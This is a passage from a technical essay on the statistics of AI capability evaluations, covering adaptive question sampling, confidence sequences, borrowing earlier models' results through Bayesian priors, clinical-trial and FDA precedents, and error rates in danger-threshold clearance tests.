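A more serious limit is that the interval describes benchmark accuracy, not generalized accuracy. If a model correctly answers half the questions in a bank of 1,000, the estimate of its generalized accuracy has a standard error of 1.6 points even after the evaluator has run them all. For a bank of 40 hacking tasks, the standard error is 7.9 points, and no method of choosing among those tasks can reduce it.

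### Stopping as soon as the interval is narrow enough

The FAQ interval is valid only if the evaluator fixes the number of questions beforehand. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) replaces it with a confidence sequence, which lets the evaluator stop at any point.

One version uses the same bets as before, with φ in place of a single result, so each question multiplies the money staked against a candidate score *m* by 1 + λ(φ − *m*). The bettor must never be able to go into debt, so the largest allowed λ depends on the range of φ. Against a score of 50%, λ can be as large as 0.67 if every question has the same chance of selection, but only 0.049 if some questions have a twentieth of that chance. Favoring informative questions can therefore slow the test by forcing smaller bets.

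The other version uses likelihood ratios, which compare the probability of each result under the factor model's predictions with its probability under the closest set of predictions that averages *m*. Hsu and Shekhar's analysis suggests that this version is less sensitive to uneven selection but more sensitive to wrong predictions. In both versions, the interval narrows more slowly when the new model doesn't match the old ones.

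Hsu and Shekhar tested this with five simulated models on 500 MMLU-Pro questions, on which the old models averaged 26%. The interval narrowed more slowly for the three simulated models that differed most from the record. Two of these averaged 83% and 94%, and the third averaged 42% with an unusual pattern of easy and hard questions. No selection rule was best for all five models, but uniform random sampling with the betting version was competitive on every one. In a separate experiment, they supplied the true chance of success on each question, and the betting version still did much worse with adaptive selection than with random selection.

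Wu and colleagues' large savings are compatible with this result because the two methods have different requirements. In a large fixed sample, a few extreme values of φ mostly average out. A betting method has to allow for the most extreme value before every bet, so uneven selection hurts it more. Hsu and Shekhar's results are also preliminary. Their main comparison used only 16 runs per simulated model, and their code checked a grid of candidate scores, a shortcut that Hsu and Shekhar say does not always preserve the guarantee.

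### What the guarantee rests on

FAQ and its sequential form are both valid because the evaluator sets each question's chance of selection, draws questions at random, and observes the new model's results directly. The old answers affect only the predictions and the selection probabilities. If the new model is very different from its predecessors, the evaluator gets a wider interval or needs a longer test.

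Borrowed scores, such as those in a mixture prior, are different because they enter the estimate without a correction. The lack of a correction was also a fault in the regressions in Zhang and colleagues' second test.

For a frontier model, the evaluator should choose the sample size as if the old answers would not help, draw the questions at random, and apply the correction with refitted predictions. If the old answers do help, the interval will be narrower than planned. The evaluator should also commit to the corrected estimate before the test, because choosing between it and the plain average afterwards would let them pick the more convenient number.

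This approach fails if the questions have leaked into the new model's training data. They may have, because old answers exist only for questions that have been around for a while. Suppose a model can answer half of all unseen questions of some kind and has memorized the answers to 30% of the bank. Its score on the bank is 65%, and FAQ will estimate that figure correctly, with a narrow interval. Unexpected successes on hard questions won't reveal the leak, because a real jump in ability would produce them too.

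Newly written questions can expose it. If the model gets 50 of 100 new questions right, its score is three standard errors below 65%. The evaluator should also run an old model on both sets, preferably one trained before the bank became public, to check that the new questions aren't harder.

The other difficulty is a lack of shared questions, because after a jump in capability the evaluator needs harder tasks, which old models have never attempted. Rerunning the old models on these tasks may not help. If they fail every task, the predictions are the same for every task, and the corrected estimate equals the plain average.

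Predictions made without old answers to the same questions have so far saved little grading. Wu and colleagues tried FAQ on GPQA this way, using the factor model's description of similarly worded MMLU-Pro questions instead. Each chosen question gave at most as much information as 1.32 random ones. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, had Claude predict a system's accuracy from its name, a few public facts and some sample questions. The prediction, made before any grading, was about as accurate as an estimate from four to eight graded answers. On eight benchmarks released after Claude's training data ended, predictions made without sample questions ranked systems little better than sorting them by release date. By grading eight more answers, an evaluator with new tasks can usually get as much information as these predictions provide.

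## Comparing complete test designs before running one

An evaluator can calculate how often a test plan would lead to a wrong decision before running any trials of the new model. Once they have chosen the tasks, the conditions, the number of trials, the stopping rule and the weight of old results, they calculate the plan's operating characteristics, which are the chances of each decision for each true success rate the model might have.

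The evaluator can calculate a simple plan's error rates with the binomial formula. For a complicated plan, the evaluator picks a true success rate, simulates results at that rate, applies the complete plan to them, and records the decision. With 10,000 repetitions, an estimated error rate near 5% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. The evaluator then repeats this for other true rates, covering no jump, a moderate jump and a large one.

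### One clearance rule, four priors

Suppose an earlier version succeeded in 30 of 100 trials, and a model counts as dangerous if it succeeds at least 50% of the time. The evaluator starts from a Beta(1, 1) prior and runs 100 trials of the new version. The new version passes if the posterior probability that its success rate is below 50% exceeds 95%. The table shows how often it passes, depending on how much weight the old results get. The last row uses a mixture prior that gives the old results an 80% chance of being relevant.

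| Weight of the old results | Passes with up to | True rate 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 successes | 99% | 62% | 4% | under 0.1% | practically zero |
| Half | 49 | over 99% | 97% | 46% | 2% | practically zero |
| Full | 58 | over 99% | over 99% | 96% | 38% | practically zero |
| Mixture | 44 | over 99% | 82% | 14% | 0.1% | practically zero |

With full weight, the evaluator would clear a model that solved 58 of 100 tasks, concluding that its success rate is probably below 50%. A model with a true rate exactly at that threshold would pass 96% of the time. Yet the plan makes almost no mistakes if the model hasn't changed or has jumped to 90%, so an evaluator who checked only those two cases would think it was the best of the four. The errors occur after a moderate jump, so the comparison should always include true rates at the threshold and slightly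 above it.

The half-weight plan makes the same decisions as a test that ignores the old results and clears any model with up to 49 successes. That test is too lenient to use, because it has a 46% chance of clearing a model whose true success rate is at the threshold. The evaluator needs about 300 new trials to clear 97% of models with a true rate of 40% while keeping false clearance at 5%.

### What borrowing does to the error rate

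Kopp‐Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, proved that this trade-off is unavoidable in many common tests. The old results are already fixed when the new trials begin, so a borrowing method only determines which new results lead to a positive decision. For a one-sided question about a single success rate, the best rule is to make a positive decision for every result on one side of a cutoff. No other rule with the same error rate has more power, whatever the true rate is. A borrowing method with that error rate can therefore match the power of the ordinary test but not exceed it.

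In the clearance example, an evaluator who gives the old results full weight can bring the false clearance rate back to 4% by raising the required posterior probability from 95% to 99.997%. But the model then passes with up to 41 successes, the same cutoff as if the evaluator had ignored the old results.

Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues worked through a trial of a drug in 40 children, after 12 of 40 adults had responded to it. The drug counts as effective if more than 20% of children respond. Without the adult results, the trial needs 13 responders to approve the drug, and the chance of approving one with a 20% response rate is 4.3%. Giving the adults half weight, or using a mixture prior, lowers the requirement to 12 responders and raises that chance to 8.8%. Setting the weight by how well the two groups agree lowers the requirement to 11 and raises the chance to 16%. Each method needed 13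 responders again once its threshold was strict enough to keep that chance below 5%.

They also invented an extreme method to show how borrowing can lose power. It uses the adult results, now 30 responders out of 100, only if the children respond at exactly the same rate. With the error rate held below 5%, the method finds the drug effective if 12 children respond, but not if 13, 14 or 15 do.

The proof doesn't apply if the old results are treated as random draws from the same distribution as the new ones. Borrowing can then raise power without raising the error rate. But treating the old results this way amounts to planning both sets of trials as a single test, which an evaluator can't do after learning that the old model solved 30 of 100 tasks.

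### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesians accept the proof but reject the requirement. In *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, Harrell distinguishes the classical error rate, which is the chance of a positive result when there is no effect, from the chance that there is no effect given a positive result. He considers the second more relevant because it is the chance that a decision already made is wrong. It depends on how common each true rate is, so the evaluator has to average over a prior.

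This calculation uses a design prior, which describes how likely the model is to be at each true level before the test. It can differ from the analysis prior, which the evaluator combines with the results. The next table uses two invented design priors. The first, for a minor update, gives the new model a 90% chance of still being at 30%, an 8% chance of being at 40%, and a 1% chance each of being at 50% and 60%. The second, for a new training run, gives it a 70% chance of being at 30%, a 10% chance each of being at 40% and 50%, and a 5% chance each of being at 60% and 90%. Each entry is the chance that a model that passes is actually at or above the threshold.

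| Weight of the old results | After a minor update | After a new training run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | 0.6% |
| Half | 0.5% | 5.6% |
| Full | 1.3% | 12.5% |

After a minor update, even full borrowing rarely clears a dangerous model, and a developer might accept the 1.3% risk. The benefit of borrowing is also small, because the plan without it already clears 96% of harmless models. After a new training run, one in eight models that pass with full borrowing is dangerous.

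Another approach limits the average error rate. Golchi and Morita (2026), in *Bayesian Design and Analysis of Precision Trials with Partial Borrowing*, average the chance of a false positive over a design prior restricted to cases where the treatment doesn't work, then choose a decision cutoff that keeps this average low. Under the new-training-run prior, half of dangerous models have a true success rate of 50%, a quarter have 60% and a quarter have 90%. An evaluator who limits the average false-clearance rate to 5% can then clear a model with up to 43 successes instead of 41, and a model with a true rate of 40% passes 76% of the time, up from 62%. But a model exactly at the 50% danger threshold now passes 9.7% of the time. If most dangerous models are near that threshold, the average false-clearance rate will be close to 10%.

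In *Can Borrowing Historical Data Ever Increase Power?*, Viele argues that whether it can depends on what error control is meant to control. He thinks borrowing past results for a trial's control group can be the better choice if the aim is fewer false positive conclusions. The closest equivalent in AI evaluation is reusing an old model's results as the baseline for a comparison, which doesn't assume the new model resembles the old one.

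Some researchers openly accept the higher error rate. *Bayesian methods: a potential path forward for sepsis trials* describes Tigris, a planned trial whose analysis uses an earlier trial's results as a prior. If the treatment does nothing, the trial has more than a 5% chance of finding a benefit. The planners add that a stricter threshold would cancel the gain in power, so their prior has no advantage for anyone who insists on strict error control.

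Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues don't oppose borrowing either. They argue that the main question is whether the prior information can be trusted, because only one true rate produces the results, and a reliable prior makes a wrong decision less likely at that rate. An evaluator has little basis for trusting prior information about a frontier model from a new training run. The averages above depend entirely on an invented 20% chance that the model is dangerous and on how that 20% is divided.

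### A simulation of 56 borrowing plans

In *Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Extrapolation of Treatment Effects*, Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues (2025) checked how borrowing methods perform in realistic simulated trials, based on six treatments tested in adults and then in younger patients. They tried 56 combinations of methods and settings in each design. The younger group ranged from one sixth the size of the adult study to the same size.

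Methods that used all of the old data often found a benefit where none existed. In four of the six cases, this happened at least 77% of the time, against a target of 2.5%. To compare power fairly, Fauvel and colleagues set an ordinary test of the new data alone to the same error rate as each borrowing method. In 93.6% of the comparisons, the two differed in power by less than one percentage point. One method gained 11 points in a single design, but nearly all of that disappeared when the control group's true response rate could differ by five points from the planned one. In the main designs, the largest loss was 28 points, for a method that first tests whether the old and new results differ and pools them if it finds no difference. Losses reached 30 points when the younger patients' results had twice the standard deviation of the adults'.

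Borrowing had a clearer effect on estimates. The next table shows typical results for five approaches. The middle columns give the mean squared error divided by the error from using the new data alone, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Method | Error if old and new effects agree | Error if the new effect is zero | Coverage of 95% intervals if the new effect is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pooling | 0.08 | 2.66 | 4% |
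| Power prior with a fixed discount | 0.20 | 1.78 | 55% |
| Robust mixture prior | 0.27 | 1.35 | 88% |
| Commensurate prior | 0.69 | 0.98 | 94% |
| New data alone | 1 | 1 | 95% |

The commensurate prior was the safest choice, largely because it borrowed little. In one design with 117 patients per group, it added the equivalent of 22 to 24 patients per group when the effects agreed, compared with 134 for the mixture prior. Its safety also depended on its settings, and with the vaguest ones its error could reach about 2.5 times the error from using the new data alone.

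For most methods, borrowing improved the estimate only if the true new effect was within about one and a half standard errors of the old estimate. In a 100-trial test of a model with a success rate near 30%, one and a half standard errors is about seven percentage points. Fauvel and colleagues point out that the new test can hardly detect a difference of that size, so the evaluator can't reliably tell from its results whether borrowing helped.

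### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA announced nonbinding draft guidance on Bayesian trials on January 12, 2026. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, Ji (2026) warns companies against reading it simply as permission to use Bayesian methods. In his view, the main demands are explicit success criteria, justified priors, operating characteristics worked out in advance, and computations that reviewers can check.

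The FDA describes three ways to set a success criterion. A company can choose the required posterior probability so that the false positive rate stays at the usual 2.5%, which suits trials that use Bayesian methods for a complex design but borrow no earlier data. A company that does borrow data can interpret the posterior probability directly if the prior accurately summarizes the knowledge available before the trial. The third way is to weigh the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. If the criterion isn't calibrated to the false positive rate, the company should report the chance of success and the chance of a correct decision, averaged over several design priors, including pessimistic ones. It should also simulate a range of conflicts between old and new data, including the case where the drug has no effect in the new group.

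This approach has contributed to approvals. In 2022, the FDA approved Rebyota, a treatment to prevent repeated gut infections, after a trial whose main analysis included results from an earlier trial of the same product.

The agency advises against using the rise in the classical error rate to measure how much a prior borrows. One reason is that a prior based on evidence of a benefit assumes that the drug has an effect, so it is inconsistent to judge that prior by what happens when the drug has no effect. That objection is weaker for a danger test, because the old results suggest that the new model is harmless, and the evaluator runs the test because that may no longer be true.

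The FDA also recommends that companies explain why a clinical trial without borrowing isn't feasible. Borrowing is most common for children and rare diseases, where patients are scarce. It is hard to justify for many AI evaluations, because an evaluator who needs 200 more trials of a language model can usually run them. The exceptions are tests where each trial takes days or costs hundreds of dollars.

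Medical devices are a closer comparison for AI systems than drugs are, because manufacturers keep revising them. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* reports that device makers borrow extensively from earlier trials, but that results can vary substantially as a device changes between generations.

### Where the trials go and when they stop

The comparison so far has varied only the prior. Design of experiments also covers which conditions to test, and choosing those poorly can do more damage than a poor prior. Suppose a model succeeds 40% of the time with a basic scaffold and 55% with an elaborate one that an attacker could build, which puts the model above the 50% threshold. The evaluator ignores old results and clears the model if it succeeds in at most 41 of 100 trials.

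If all 100 trials use the basic scaffold, the model passes 62% of the time. Running 400 trials with the same scaffold and 95% rule raises the chance of passing to 99%, because the extra trials still don't test the model with the elaborate scaffold. Splitting 100 trials evenly between the two scaffolds lowers the chance to 11%. The evaluator can also use 200 trials in total, spending 50 on each scaffold to find the stronger one and then running the 100-trial test with that scaffold on new tasks. The model then passes about 4% of the time, nearly always because the first stage picked the weaker scaffold. No prior or stopping rule could make up for leaving out the elaborate scaffold.

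Stopping rules mainly affect how many trials a test needs. The next table gives the average number for three plans without borrowing. All three keep false clearance at about 5% or less. A model with a true rate of 40% passes only 62% of the time under the first two plans. It passes 80% of the time under Wald's test, which is set up here to compare 40% with 50%.

| Plan | True rate 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 90% |
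|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100 trials | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Up to 100, stopping when the verdict can't change | 84 | 93 | 84 | 70 | 47 |
| Wald's test | 45 | 95 | 66 | 26 | 9 |

A fixed test with the same 80% power would need about 150 trials, though an individual run of Wald's test can take many more.

These methods mostly cover different parts of a test, so an evaluator can combine them by spreading trials over conditions with a factorial design, stopping by a sequential rule, and reporting a Bayesian estimate. They conflict mainly over whether old results may influence the decision, and the answer depends on what changed and what the decision is.

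### Which combination to use

For a minor update, such as a quantized copy of a thoroughly tested model, borrowing data from earlier tests is reasonable if the aim is to estimate a score. A commensurate or mixture prior limits the resulting error if the update changed more than expected. The evaluator should run both versions on the same tasks and repeat a few of the old trials to check that the setup hasn't changed. Most conditions can stay as they were, but any that the update might affect are worth varying. A fixed number of trials is simplest, because the evaluator can predict the variance fairly well.

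For a new model, old results should help plan the test but have no weight in the final estimate. They can suggest which tasks to prepare and which conditions to vary, and they can make a score more precise through a correction that stays valid even when they predict the new model's results poorly. The evaluator starts with a pilot over a wide range of difficulty, spreads trials across several scaffolds and budgets, and uses a confidence sequence if the number of trials needed is hard to predict. This plan takes more trials than one that includes old results in the estimate, but a jump in capability won't bias the score.

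Testing a model against a danger threshold requires strict control of false clearance, even if the developer describes the change as minor. The evaluator first looks for the strongest setup, then tests it on new, randomly chosen tasks, with the null hypothesis that the model is dangerous. For this second stage, Wald's sequential test suits trials run one after another, and a few planned looks at the data suit trials run in large batches.

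When trials are too expensive for adequate power, the evaluator can accept a higher error rate and state it in the plan. A rule that clears a model with 43 or fewer successes in 100 trials has a false-clearance rate of just under 10%, and readers of the plan can judge whether that is acceptable. Borrowing with a mixture prior also raises the false-clearance rate, to 14%, but a reader who sees only "95% posterior probability" would not know that.

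### What to fix in writing

Before the first trial of the new model, the evaluator should write down:

- the estimand, the danger threshold, and the false-clearance rate at that threshold
- the pool of tasks, the method of drawing from it, the conditions to vary and the order of the trials
- the scoring rules, including what happens to trials that crash
- the stopping rule, the maximum number of trials, and the verdict if the test reaches that maximum undecided
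- the exact prior, the earlier versions it draws on, and the reason for leaving out any others
- the alternative priors for which the evaluator will also report results
- the operating characteristics of the plan and of at least one simpler plan

The last three items closely follow the FDA's draft. The FDA asks companies to show that they didn't select only favorable old studies, and to compare any complex design with simpler ones. It also suggests that settling the borrowing method before anyone has seen the old results can help. AI evaluators have usually seen their old results already, so the latest they can defensibly settle the method is before the new model's first trial.

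Suppose the new version in the clearance example solves 45 of its 100 tasks. The posterior probability that its success rate is below 50% is 84% without the old results and 99.3% with half weight on them. An evaluator who didn't commit to a prior before seeing this result can cite a respectable analysis for either clearing the model or holding it back.
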